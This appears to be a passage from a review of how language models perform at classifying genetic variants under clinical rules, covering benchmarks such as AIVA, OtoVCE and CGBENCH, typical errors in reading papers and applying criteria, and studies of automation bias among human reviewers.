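The 464 uncertain variants that AIVA raised to a pathogenic class are a bigger problem, because doctors act on the class they receive. They make up about one in six of the uncertain variants. In 13% of the cases where AIVA called a variant pathogenic, the panel had not. Some of these variants may really be pathogenic, and AIVA may have found papers that appeared after the panel's decision. But most uncertain variants that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign, so it would be unwise to assume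 that AIVA was ahead of the panels. AIVA's rate is still lower than the 34% to 57% that Costa and colleagues found for rule-based programs, although the variants were different.

AIVA's lead also depended heavily on the disease. On von Willebrand disease, a bleeding disorder, AIVA scored 91.2% and BIAS-2015 scored 63.4%. On the cancer gene *TP53*, AIVA scored 48.0% and BIAS-2015 scored 59.4%. On the 31 variants from the panel for epilepsy and sodium channels, the closest match to our four-year-old, AIVA scored 66.7% and BIAS-2015 scored 58.5%.

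Part of AIVA's lead may come from extra information rather than better reasoning. The request to AIVA named the disease, while rule-based programs typically start from a file of variants. Ghasemnejad, Liang and colleagues found in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ACMG/AMP-based Variant Classification Tools* that programs that make good use of the patient's symptoms were better at ranking the causal variant near the top. AIVA's second benchmark has the same problem. AIVA ranked the causal gene first for 66.7% of 1,396 simulated patients, compared with 59.5% for LIRICAL, a program that matches symptoms to diseases. According to mamidihealth's *Benchmarking AIVA (Part 2)*, AIVA also received a disease identifier, which for a known disease can lead directly to the gene. LIRICAL received only the symptoms and the variants.

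AIVA could probably also have looked up the panels' answers, which are public in ClinVar and in ClinGen's own repository. According to mamidihealth, the system queries databases and the literature while it works. The agent's listing on PyPI, a public software index, includes web search and a tool for extracting the text of any page. The published request for the classification test has no instruction to ignore ClinVar or the panels' records. Some of the answers may also have been in Gemini's training data.

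AIVA missed 19% of the answers and did very badly on *TP53*, so it clearly didn't copy the answers every time. Its score probably reflects both reasoning and retrieval, in unknown proportions. A cleaner test would use variants that panels classified after the model's training ended, with web access off and the panels' records blocked.

### What a model's verdict would be worth

The case for giving points to a language model's verdict starts from how predictors are treated. Like the verdict, a REVEL score isn't an observation of a patient, but it can earn up to four points because researchers have measured how often such scores are right. They can measure a language model's verdicts the same way. AIVA gave a pathogenic class to 88% of the variants that panels called pathogenic and to 0.9% of those they called benign. The ratio is about 99 to 1, which converts to just over 6 points. Taken at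 face value, AIVA's verdict could make a variant likely pathogenic without any other evidence.

That number shows why the analogy fails. A predictor's score covers one kind of evidence, which has its own category and limit in the rules. AIVA bases its verdict on whatever it found, including population data, predictions and published experiments, all of which the curator scores separately. In our example, the model may have concluded "likely pathogenic" because neither parent carries the variant and gnomAD doesn't contain it. The curator has already given those facts 5 points, so the verdict may add nothing.

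The 99 to 1 figure also leaves out the uncertain variants, on which AIVA did worst, and it would be inflated if AIVA looked up any of the answers. The figure wouldn't stay valid for long either, because a language model's answer can change with the wording of the request, the model version and the pages it retrieves, whereas REVEL gives a variant the same score every time. A laboratory would have to freeze the whole system and test it again after every update.

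Researchers could in principle calibrate the model more fairly by taking variants that already have 5 points from other evidence and measuring how often its "likely pathogenic" verdict is correct among them. If it were correct much more often than expected from the points alone, the model would be adding information, and the case for crediting it would be much stronger. AIVA's benchmark does not test this. Until someone does, a model's verdict, like a reputable source's, is a reason to look at the variant again. If the argument includes a patient or an experiment that the curator had missed, the curator can read the paper and give the points to that evidence.

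Language models also apply the rules unevenly. Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues (2025) found in *VariantBench* that models handled population frequency well but underused the most heavily weighted criteria unless the evidence was unambiguous. A calculator applies the rules consistently, so it makes sense to have the model read the evidence and a calculator add up the results using fixed rules.

### When the model only extracts evidence

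In this second design, the model reports what the papers contain but does not classify the variant. Slides from the National Academies describe a narrow version of this for PS4, the criterion for how often a variant occurs in patients. Models search 281 publications for 128 variants and count the patients who have both the variant and matching symptoms. A reviewer can check a count against the paper much more easily than they can check an overall verdict.

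Extraction also introduces errors. *Evidence Aggregator*, a Microsoft system, found 97% of the relevant papers and 92% of the variants in them, but was right only about 80% of the time on individual details such as the inheritance pattern or the patient's symptoms. If a criterion depends on three such details and the errors are independent, all three will be right in about half of cases (0.8³). The system still reduced analysts' review time by 34%, so imperfect extraction can be useful when people check it.

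*OtoVCE*, the hearing-loss system that already appeared in connection with double counting, is the most fully described example. It works in four stages:

1. It collects scores from six predictors, population frequencies, known variants from ClinVar and the output of its own protein model, which was trained on hearing-loss variants. The protein model predicts both whether a variant is pathogenic and how it would cause harm.
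2. Seventeen fixed rules, based on those of ClinGen's hearing-loss panel, turn this material into criteria and a provisional class. Two of the rules rely on the protein model.
3. If the variant is still uncertain, the system retrieves papers and DeepSeek-V3, a general language model from 2024, grades the evidence for PS3, BS3 (experiments that show no damage) and PS4. It has to cite a PubMed identifier, the catalogue number of a paper, for its evidence. Software then removes any identifier that doesn't exist.
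4. The formula from Tavtigian and colleagues combines everything into a probability and a class.

OtoVCE reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 1,885 variants that ClinVar had classified after the start of 2024. The protein model alone reached 0.993, so reading papers contributed little to this result. To isolate the language model's contribution, the developers tested the system with the protein model's two rules switched off. The remaining rules reached 0.965. Adding the literature raised this to 0.976 and increased the share of pathogenic variants found at a 1% false-positive rate by 5.5 percentage points. The developers call the gain modest and concede that it would not justify a new system by itself. They see the main benefit as the format of the output, which gives a curator graded criteria and papers to check.

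OtoVCE's agreement with people was also moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 on the 50 test variants that ClinGen's hearing-loss panel had classified. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. Because there were so few variants, the plausible range is wide, from 0.34 to 0.77. OtoVCE and the panel both placed 27 variants on either the pathogenic or the benign side, and they chose the same side every time, so their disagreements were about when the evidence is sufficient.

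OtoVCE's clearest errors show that careful extraction can't fix problems in other parts of the system. Its final class contradicted the database label for 47 of 4,925 variants. The developers say 26 of these were probably database errors, because at least 75% of the predictors agreed with OtoVCE. But OtoVCE itself uses predictors, so their agreement is weak confirmation. When the developers checked the nine variants on which all predictors agreed, current ClinVar records supported OtoVCE on three and contradicted it on three. The other three had no current record.

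Two of the three contradicted variants replace a glycine, the smallest amino acid, in the collagen gene *COL11A1*. The third is in the motor region of *MYH9*. Predictors give changes of this kind scores at or near the maximum. The developers suggest that such a variant can still be harmless for reasons that don't show in the protein's sequence, such as other versions of the protein compensating. The language model receives only the variants that the fixed rules leave uncertain, so it would never have received these if the rules had already classed them as pathogenic. The developers propose requiring at least one item of non-computational evidence whenever all the predictors give their maximum scores. That would be a sensible rule for any system of this type, and it would add little work, because a curator would want such evidence anyway.

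### Evidence found under a cue

When OtoVCE's language model reads the papers, its prompt includes the protein model's prediction of how the variant causes harm: by loss of function, by interfering with the normal protein, or by stopping the protein from reaching its place in the cell. To measure the effect of this cue, the developers ran 1,930 uncertain variants twice with the same papers, language model and grading instructions, changing only the cue.

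With the cue, the model cited 7.1 times as many papers per variant. It applied PS3 at moderate strength or higher 2.1 times as often, and PS4 8.8 times as often. When the developers then used only the extracted evidence to separate pathogenic from benign variants, the AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.715.

They describe the result without the cue as no better than chance, which may understate the model's reliability. Suppose the model found solid evidence for 7% of the pathogenic variants and reported none for any other variant, pathogenic or benign. The other 93% of comparisons between a pathogenic and a benign variant would be ties, which count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.5, or 0.535. A cautious model that was never wrong about the evidence it reported could therefore get the same score as one that was mostly guessing. A reviewer needs to know how many benign variants gained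 points once the cue was added, which an AUROC doesn't show.

The cue has a respectable argument in its favour. Human curators also start with the mechanism. The first of Farris's four steps for judging an experiment is to define how the disease arises, because an assay that measures the wrong function is irrelevant. An experiment's result also doesn't depend on who reads it. If an altered protein keeps 10% of its activity, a cue that leads the model to the paragraph reporting this has helped it find a real observation. The cue also produced all seven of the moderate or stronger BS3 findings, so it did not favour only pathogenicity.

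But Farris's first step concerns the disease, whereas OtoVCE's cue concerns the variant. A reader who knows that a gene causes deafness through loss of function can tell which experiments matter, but being told that this particular variant probably causes loss of function suggests their results. The prompt always named whichever of the three harmful mechanisms scored highest, even for a harmless variant. The rise in PS4 is the hardest to explain without bias, because the number of patients in a paper doesn't depend on the mechanism. Either the model had been missing real patients before it was given the cue, or the cue made it count patients more leniently.

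The difference matters because the protein model's prediction already earns its own points. A variant might have 4 points from the fixed rules, 2 of them from the protein model. If a published experiment deserves 1 more point when read without the cue, the variant stays uncertain with 5. If the cue leads the language model to grade the same experiment as moderate, the total is 6 and the variant becomes likely pathogenic. The protein model would then have contributed 3 of the 6 points, with one of them counted as experimental evidence.

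The cue also leaves a gap in one of OtoVCE's safeguards. The developers measured the 0.011 gain from adding the literature using the same variants that had trained the protein model, so they switched off the protein model's two rules to keep memorised labels from helping. They don't describe switching off the cue, which comes from the same model. What the protein model learned from those labels could therefore have affected the result through the prompt.

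Stating the wrong mechanism in the prompt would help show whether the cue guides the language model or just encourages it to find evidence, which would be the case if it found just as much with the false cue. The developers did test wrong mechanisms, but they reversed the fixed rules that use the mechanism, not the statement in the prompt. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03 in that test. The protein model predicted the wrong mechanism for about one in eight of the 137 variants used to check it, so false cues also occur in ordinary use.

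Evidence that a model finds under a cue can still count if a second reader, human or machine, grades it without the cue. The second reader would see only the passages the model found and the grading instructions. Interpreting a variant with the language model costs about $0.0004, so a second automated reading would be almost free. If the two grades differ, the curator should open the paper before awarding any points.

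## How a convincing argument can be wrong

Suppose a model's argument about the four-year-old with seizures contains this sentence: "A 2021 study found that R158W abolishes the channel's activity in cultured cells, so PS3 applies at strong strength and the variant is likely pathogenic." In this made-up example, R158W means tryptophan (W) replaces arginine (R) at position 158 of the protein. A careful curator could have written the sentence, but it could be wrong in at least six ways that a reader couldn't detect from the wording.

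| Step in the argument | How the sentence could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Identifying the variant | The study tested a different change that also goes by the name R158W |
| Reading the paper | The altered channel kept half of its activity |
| Applying the criterion | The researchers measured an activity that has nothing to do with the disease, so PS3 does not apply |
| Setting the strength | The experiment had too few controls and should count only as supporting evidence |
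| Looking for contrary evidence | Another study found normal activity, and the argument leaves it out |
| Reaching the class | The variant is likely pathogenic, but the model remembered this from its training and the study does not show it |

Researchers have measured several of these errors, but mostly in models released in 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Newer models probably make fewer of them, so the published rates are a better guide to which steps are hard than to how often a current system fails.

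There are fewer results for 2026 models, and they measure a different skill. Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues (2026), at LatchBio, gave AI agents 118 tasks in finding and interpreting variants. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rates of the 26 configurations, at 42.1% each. The tasks mainly involve analysing sequencing data, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread a paper. This benchmark, *VariantBench*, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Basharat and colleagues.

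### The wrong variant

Papers may identify the same variant by its DNA change, its protein change, a database number or a shorthand such as R158W. The position also depends on which transcript, or version of the gene's RNA, the researchers used for numbering. If one version of the protein lacks the first 38 amino acids, its position 158 is position 196 in the full-length version. Two papers can then use "R158W" for different variants, and the one that numbers from the shorter version lists the child's variant as R120W.

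Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, tested how well models handle this. They built AcmGENTIC, a system that finds and reads experimental papers about a variant. They took variants to which ClinGen's curators had applied PS3 or BS3 and paired them with the papers the curators had cited, which gave 466 variant-paper pairs. For each pair, a model received the whole paper and a list of the variant's names, and had to find the variant in the paper before it could report an experiment.

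The model gpt-4o-mini failed to find the variant in 26% of the pairs, and o4-mini failed in about 30%. The models gave no verdict in these cases, as the researchers intended, so they did not attribute a result to the wrong variant. But experts had used all of these papers as evidence about the variant, so most of the failures were probably missed evidence. Some papers, though, may have named the variant only in a supplement that the model didn't receive.

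A false match would be more dangerous, but these pairs can't be used to measure how often one occurs, because the set contained no papers about a similar-looking variant that a model might mistake for the right one. Saadat and Fellay also excluded 63 pairs whose variant names they could not standardise, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

*Precision Grounding* (Du, Nagy and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o to summarise 50 variants for clinicians. With web search, the model sometimes summarised the wrong variant or gave the wrong class. Both errors disappeared when the researchers instead supplied database records looked up by the variant's ClinVar number. A genetics expert's average rating of the summaries' accuracy rose from 4.02 to 4.76 out of 5, though the model still sometimes cited the wrong criteria or overstated how harmful a variant was.

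Models can also confuse one gene with another. Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues (2025), in *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*, asked GPT-4 to rank candidate genes for 32 families with undiagnosed diseases and to explain its choices. It linked *MYH4* to deafness, but the known link is with *MYH14*. It also described a "TOR3A syndrome" that the researchers could not find in the literature, apparently by confusing *TOR3A* with *TOR1A*, which is linked to a movement disorder. Such mistakes are easy to miss because much of the description is true of the similarly named gene.

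### A real paper that does not support the claim

An invented reference is the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can look it up. OtoVCE's software, for example, removes PubMed identifiers that don't exist. Invention is mainly a risk when a model writes references from memory. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models this way, on references in neurocritical care. According to the study, this set-up doesn't reflect optimised systems, so its rates would not apply to one that searches PubMed first.

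An identifier that leads to a real paper shows only that the paper exists. The reviewer still has to check whether the paper mentions the variant, whether the experiment had the stated result, and whether that result satisfies the criterion.

Even an exact quotation from the source does not guarantee that a model's answer is correct. *Show Your Work* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on a simpler task than variant interpretation. The models had to classify cancer trials from their abstracts as covering localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither, and quote a supporting passage word for word. Keeping only the answers whose quotations appeared in the abstract barely changed the pattern of errors.

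A model can evidently copy a sentence word for word and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Keeping only the answers whose quotations supported the label, as judged by another language model, raised the macro F1 score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.78 to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, but left fewer answers.

The best measurement of misreading comes from a related field, tumour genetics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) built a test called CIViC-Fact from a public database of what cancer variants mean for diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. A model received a claim and a piece of text, and had to say whether the text supported the claim, refuted it or contained too little information to tell. In just over half of the questions, the text was a curator's summary of a paper, and in the rest it came from the paper itself.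 The researchers also altered some claims to imitate curators' mistakes, such as naming a disease too broadly.

GPT-4.1 chose the right answer 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 did so 72% of the time. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 89% after training on the task. When software selected the passages instead of an expert, the trained model still reached 85%, compared with 59% for larger models without the training. The experts agreed only 77.9% of the time, and 88% of their disagreements were about whether the passages contained enough information. Some of the models' errors were therefore probably on questions that experts also disagree about.

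Experts also checked the explanations and found major errors in 14% of GPT-4.1's. In one, GPT-4.1 stated that the paper had tested ibuprofen, which was mentioned in the claim it was checking but was not among the study's treatments. The model seems to have attributed a detail from the claim to the paper, and the mechanism cue in OtoVCE's prompt raises the same concern. This error may be especially likely in a model's argument if the model has already settled on a class and is looking for papers to support it.

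Models sometimes catch errors in published papers. One paper in the set called a variant S80I in one place and S80N everywhere else. Gemini 2.5 used the DNA code to determine which amino acid was meant and correctly treated S80I as a misprint.

The 14% figure doesn't transfer directly to rare disease. The researchers limited each answer to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, and asked for the label first, which left little room for visible reasoning. On the other hand, the models received short passages, whereas a system that interprets rare variants usually has to find the relevant paragraph itself. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) has a benchmark closer to that work, including questions on which a system must reject a plausible paper that doesn't apply.

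### A criterion that is not met

A model can read a paper correctly and still apply a criterion that the paper doesn't satisfy. For instance, ClinGen's panel for lysosomal storage disorders lets curators apply BS2 at strong strength when a healthy adult has the variant in both copies of the gene. It also accepts a person of any age with two altered copies if the enzyme GAA works normally. A report of a healthy toddler with two altered copies doesn't meet the rule without an enzyme measurement, even though it sounds like good evidence that the variant is harmless.

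*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested this step on the records of ClinGen's panels. In each of 242 questions, a model received a variant, a disease, the text of one paper and the panel's wording of one criterion. It had to answer "met" or "not met" and explain why. The panels had judged the criterion met in 43% of the questions.

The last column of the table follows from the other figures and that 43%.

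| Model | Answered "met" | Met criteria it recognised | Unmet criteria it recognised | "Met" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 80% | 44% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 80% | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 66% | 72% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 68% | 75% | 38% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 61% | 75% | 49% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 57% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 66% | 60% | 44% |
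| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

Four of the eight models declared about two thirds of the criteria met. A reviewer who knew nothing about a case would put the chance that the criterion was met at 43%, and an answer of "met" from GPT-4o should raise that only to 52%. Checking the references would not have exposed any of these errors, because every paper in the test was real and experts had cited it for that criterion.

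Some of the models' wrong answers may have been reasonable. Queen and colleagues left out supplements, figures and tables, where much of the evidence on variants appears. That could easily explain why a model missed a criterion, but it explains less well why a model declared too many met. A panel may also have rejected a criterion for a reason the model could not have found in the paper, such as avoiding double counting. Worked examples in the prompt made little difference, raising GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.634 to 0.657 at best.

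The models did worse when they had to name the criterion themselves. GPT-4o usually chose one on the correct side, pathogenic or benign (86% precision), but only 38% of its choices were the exact criterion the panel had applied. The best model, o4-mini, reached 42%.

Models also tend to report too much evidence. In a third test, on whether a gene causes a disease, four models extracted an average of 2.3 to 3.4 pieces of experimental evidence from each paper, while ClinGen's curators recorded 1.3. A longer list makes an argument look more thorough, but it also gives the model more chances to count one experiment twice.

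Criteria are much easier to apply when the evidence is given as numbers. Basharat and colleagues gave three models the population frequency and prediction scores of 100 variants and asked which of five criteria applied. For PM2, the criterion for rarity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.93. Both scored about zero on PS1, which applies when a known pathogenic variant causes the same change in the protein. Their scores rose to about 1 when the prompt stated whether ClinVar contained such a variant, so the models could apply the rule but had lacked the information it required.

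The models' final classes were less accurate, with Gemini 2.5 Flash right about half the time, but this is partly due to the answer key. The key lists 20 variants as "pathogenic", but the benchmark's three criteria for pathogenicity add up to only 7 points at their assigned strengths (4 for PS1, 2 for PM2 and 1 for PP3), which makes a variant likely pathogenic. GPT-4o gave that class to about 80% of the "pathogenic" variants when it had the ClinVar information, and the benchmark counted those answers as errors.

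The key also treats PP3 as met when REVEL exceeds 0.5, although ClinGen gives no points below 0.644. The scores for single criteria are therefore more useful than those for the class. However, the key does not explain all of the wrong classes, because GPT-4o called about 72% of the likely pathogenic variants uncertain even though their criteria reached 7 points.

### The right criterion at the wrong strength

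Grading an experiment as strong rather than supporting evidence adds 3 points, which can move a variant from 3 points (uncertain significance) to 6 (likely pathogenic). The argument would include the same paper and the same result either way.

Models perform poorly on this judgement. When Saadat and Fellay asked models to choose one of four strengths, o4-mini matched the curators in 34% of the cases it decided, and gpt-4o-mini in 36%. Random guessing would give 25%.

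The strength of evidence from an assay depends more on how well the assay has been tested than on how dramatic the result is. A complete loss of protein activity in a poorly tested assay is weaker evidence than a 50% loss in an assay with a long record of separating harmful variants from harmless ones. Under AcmGENTIC's instructions, a result can be given moderate strength only if it comes from a validated assay with at least 11 control variants. The dramatic result is usually in the abstract, but the controls may appear only in a figure, a supplement or an earlier paper.

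The low agreement may make the models look worse than they are. The curators rated the strength of evidence for the variant as a whole, which may rest on several papers, but the models were given one paper at a time. Panels also adapt the rules for their own genes. Nobody measured how often two groups of curators would agree on the same papers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 34%.

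Queen and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different scoring scale. In their gene–disease test, curators start from a default score for each type of experiment and raise or lower it according to quality. When the best model, o4-mini, found the right type of evidence, it matched the curators on whether to raise, lower or keep the default only 45% of the time. A reviewer therefore has good reason to judge the strength of the evidence from the paper before looking at the model's grade.

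### Contrary evidence left out

An argument can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate, because it can omit a relevant paper. Suppose a supporting experiment gives the four-year-old's variant its sixth point, but a second experiment found normal function, which would remove that point. If the argument cites only the first experiment, a reviewer who checks every citation will find nothing wrong.

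No study here directly measured how often models omit contrary evidence, but Saadat and Fellay's results allow a rough estimate. On the pairs where o4-mini had found the variant and reached a verdict, it was right 96% of the time about whether the experiment showed damage. That is only about six percentage points better than always answering "damaging", because about 90% of those experiments did show damage.

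The papers that showed no damage are a better test. The published percentages correspond to 24 correct answers out of 29 for o4-mini and 13 out of 35 for gpt-4o-mini. Although gpt-4o-mini's overall accuracy was 93%, it reported most of these experiments as evidence of harm.

A contrary paper also has to pass the earlier steps. AcmGENTIC first screens abstracts, and o4-mini kept 88.5% of the relevant papers at that stage. It then found the variant in 69% of pairs and reached a verdict on 92% of those. If these steps are independent and work equally well for both kinds of paper, a contrary paper has about a 47% chance of reaching the reviewer with the right label (0.885 × 0.69 × 0.92 × 0.83).

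For gpt-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 24%, compared with 65% for a paper that shows damage. Another 41% of the contrary papers would reach the reviewer as evidence of damage. With such a model, reading errors across several papers push the total towards pathogenic rather than cancelling out.

Some relevant papers never reach the AI. Queen and colleagues could automatically download free full text for only about 20% of the papers they wanted from ClinGen's variant records. Abstracts are a poor substitute, since 61% of the clinically relevant claims in the cancer database that Reisle and colleagues used depend on results or tables that the abstract leaves out. Reisle and colleagues also point out that negative findings are less common in scientific publications. A rare variant may have only one contrary paper, so missing it means missing all the published evidence on that side.

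AcmGENTIC's reports reduce this risk by listing which papers the system retrieved, which it screened out and which it could not download. A reviewer would not see this information in a polished paragraph with four references.

### The right class for the wrong reasons

Models sometimes reach the correct class in ways that have little to do with the evidence they cite. Queen and colleagues tested for this by withholding the paper. In one version of the test, they gave the model only the paper's PubMed number, and in another they gave it the number of a random, unrelated paper. The table gives the precision of the models' answers, first for the direction of the evidence (pathogenic or benign) and then for the exact criterion.

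| Model | What it was measured on | Full paper | Correct number only | Random number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direction | 86% | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Exact criterion | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama 4 | Direction | 84% | 75% | 77% |
| Llama 4 | Exact criterion | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| o4-mini | Direction | 74% | 88% | 85% |
| o4-mini | Exact criterion | 42% | 24% | 20% |

o4-mini got the direction right more often when given a random number and no paper than when it could read the evidence. Queen and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned how the variants were classified. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the criteria in the test were on the pathogenic side, so a model could score well by usually answering "pathogenic". Either way, two of the three models could usually choose the right side without any evidence, so a correct direction does little to show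 that a model has understood the paper. The much larger drop in the rows for the exact criterion shows that naming it did require the paper.

A model can't have memorized the classification of a variant that nobody has classified. On records from after November 2024, when the newest model's training data ended, precision for the exact criterion fell from 39% to 27% for GPT-4o and from 43% to 28% for o4-mini. There were few such records, and the margins of error are around ten percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

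Queen and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with the curators', but only in cases where the model had chosen the right criterion. Another language model judged whether the two explanations referred to the same evidence and drew similar conclusions. They matched in 49% of cases for GPT-4o without examples and 70% when it had 30 examples to imitate, with Llama 4 and o4-mini in between. By this measure, the model justified the right criterion differently from the curator in the remaining cases.

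The judge was too lenient for these figures to be exact. Queen and colleagues checked it against a manual review of 40 explanations, done with help from a medical trainee. It accepted every explanation that the reviewers considered a match, but also 55% of those they considered different. If it made errors at the same rate in the main test, GPT-4o's best result would fall from 70.4% to about 34% (from m + 0.55 × (1 − m) = 0.704, where m is the true share of matches). The same correction makes the 49% negative, which is impossible, so 40 explanations are too few to correct the results reliably.

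The judge may also have marked valid reasoning as wrong, because it measured agreement with the curator and a paper can contain two valid reasons for applying the same criterion. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's improvement with examples may be partly stylistic, because the examples taught it to write like a ClinGen curator.

Other automatic measures of explanations are no more reassuring. Basharat and colleagues scored whether a model's reasons mentioned the numbers relevant to each criterion. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 95%, while Claude 3 Opus reached about 42%. But a model can repeat a frequency without using it in the decision, and Basharat and colleagues call the score a surface-level proxy. Du and colleagues tried several standard measures of how closely a summary resembles an expert's text, and none correlated significantly with a human expert's accuracy scores.

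Human reviewers can judge an explanation's truth separately from its relevance. When Kafkas and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations out of 5, the explanations averaged 3.8 for truthfulness but only 2.1 for relevance to the patient's symptoms. For one family, GPT-4's explanation was that *GPR107* encodes a glucose receptor and might therefore be involved. The researchers could find no evidence that the receptor binds glucose, and the patient's symptoms had no clear connection with glucose. The rest of the description was largely correct, which made the explanation more believable.

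Du and colleagues class a wrong criterion as clinically negligible if the variant's overall class is right. That is reasonable for the patient's current report, but the wrong criterion stays in the record. If a laboratory later withdraws one of the other criteria, the variant may keep its class only because of an experiment that never supported it. Counts of wrong classes, such as AIVA's 19%, do not include this kind of error.

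## How reviewers respond when the machine has answered first

Laboratories rely on human reviewers to catch errors in a model's argument, but a reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer may judge the variant differently from one who starts with the evidence. Researchers first described this problem in aviation and named it automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the usual definition in a discussion of hiring software. The definition covers commission errors, in which people follow a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

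Suppose the software applies PS3 to the four-year-old's variant because of an experiment on a different variant. A reviewer who accepts the criterion makes a commission error. If the true cause of the seizures is another variant, which the software ranked 40th, a reviewer who stops reading at the tenth makes an omission error. Somebody may later check the false PS3 claim because it is in the record, but the omission leaves no such claim to check.

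### What makes the errors more likely

Branda (2026) says that a seemingly reliable tool and a heavy workload both encourage people to accept automatic recommendations uncritically. These conditions reinforce each other. If the software is wrong about one variant in 50, a reviewer who checks everything finds no error 49 times out of 50, and each check leaves less time for the next patient. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes automation bias to how people divide their attention. On that account, even careful people are vulnerable, because they direct their attention where it seems to be needed.

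The same paper argues that fluent explanations make a language model's output more credible. A REVEL score of 0.95 doesn't have this advantage because it comes without an explanation.

There is only limited evidence that reviewers do worse when they see the machine's answer before forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians received the AI's opinion either first or second. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In two of the experiments below, participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, and many still changed their minds after receiving wrong advice.

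### Evidence from genetics

No published study appears to have measured automation bias among people who review variants in a laboratory. *Hard to Halt*, which has the term in its title, tests software agents that request insurers' approval for genome sequencing, not human reviewers. *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* (Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 215 American genetics clinicians and trainees about their use of AI and their attitudes to it, but doesn't show how well they work with it. In a 2026 digest from NSGC, the American genetic counsellors' society, the editors ask whether the profession risks outsourcing its critical thinking, but none of the studies they list measures this.

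The closest experiment, reported in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), used faces instead of variants. Working with the US National Institutes of Health, the researchers showed 31 medical geneticists photographs of 18 children and asked them to choose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected" for each child. The geneticists then saw the AI's prediction and its probability, and answered again. Thirteen of the 31 also saw explanations, mainly maps of the parts of the face that had influenced the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of them.

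When the AI was right, the geneticists' accuracy rose by 19.0 percentage points without explanations and 14.6 with them. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.3 points without explanations and 20.5 with them. In one case, the AI gave an 89.5% probability of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome for a child who had Kabuki syndrome, and both groups became less accurate. The AI helped mostly with children whose features were obvious, and average accuracy on the nine harder photographs fell slightly in both groups.

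These participants resemble the people who review variants, and most had more than ten years' experience. But they had to answer from a photograph alone, whereas a variant reviewer can open the paper, ask for another test or leave the variant uncertain. The experiment shows that people with specialist training in genetics can still be misled by wrong advice, although its 21-point result shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a laboratory.

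Interviews suggest how laboratory staff might behave. Mastrianni, Twede and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Sensemaking*, interviewed 17 genetics professionals about whole-genome analysis, which takes about 7.3 hours of active work per case. One analyst said that a lot of that time goes on "trying to make sure you haven't missed something". This worry guards against omission errors, but it is also tiring. Gathering the literature was one of the two tasks that all five analysts in a later exercise most wanted to give to an AI assistant.

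*Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* (King, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups held in 2022 with 21 Australian clinicians and laboratory staff. Participants considered a final human check essential. Some also wanted to understand how the software had reached its results, but one scientist would question the results only if "really weird and unfortunate variants keep falling out". That approach might expose a program that returns too many implausible variants, but not one that discards the right variant, because the remaining list would look normal.

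### When researchers make the advice wrong

The best-controlled evidence comes from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

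This trial comes closest to variant work in that the physicians read language-model text containing plausible errors. It also suggests that a training course is not enough protection, although the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped. But the researchers introduced errors into half the cases, far more than a laboratory would tolerate. The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians had no published papers about them to check, whereas a model's argument about a variant usually cites some.

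Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw grades that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested grade was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

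Grading a mammogram is similar to classifying a variant in that both place ambiguous evidence on a short scale where neighbouring grades can lead to different care. Experience probably helps variant reviewers too, but not enough. The size of the drop would probably be different for them, because the mammogram system was simulated, its errors were very frequent and no patient's care depended on the answers.

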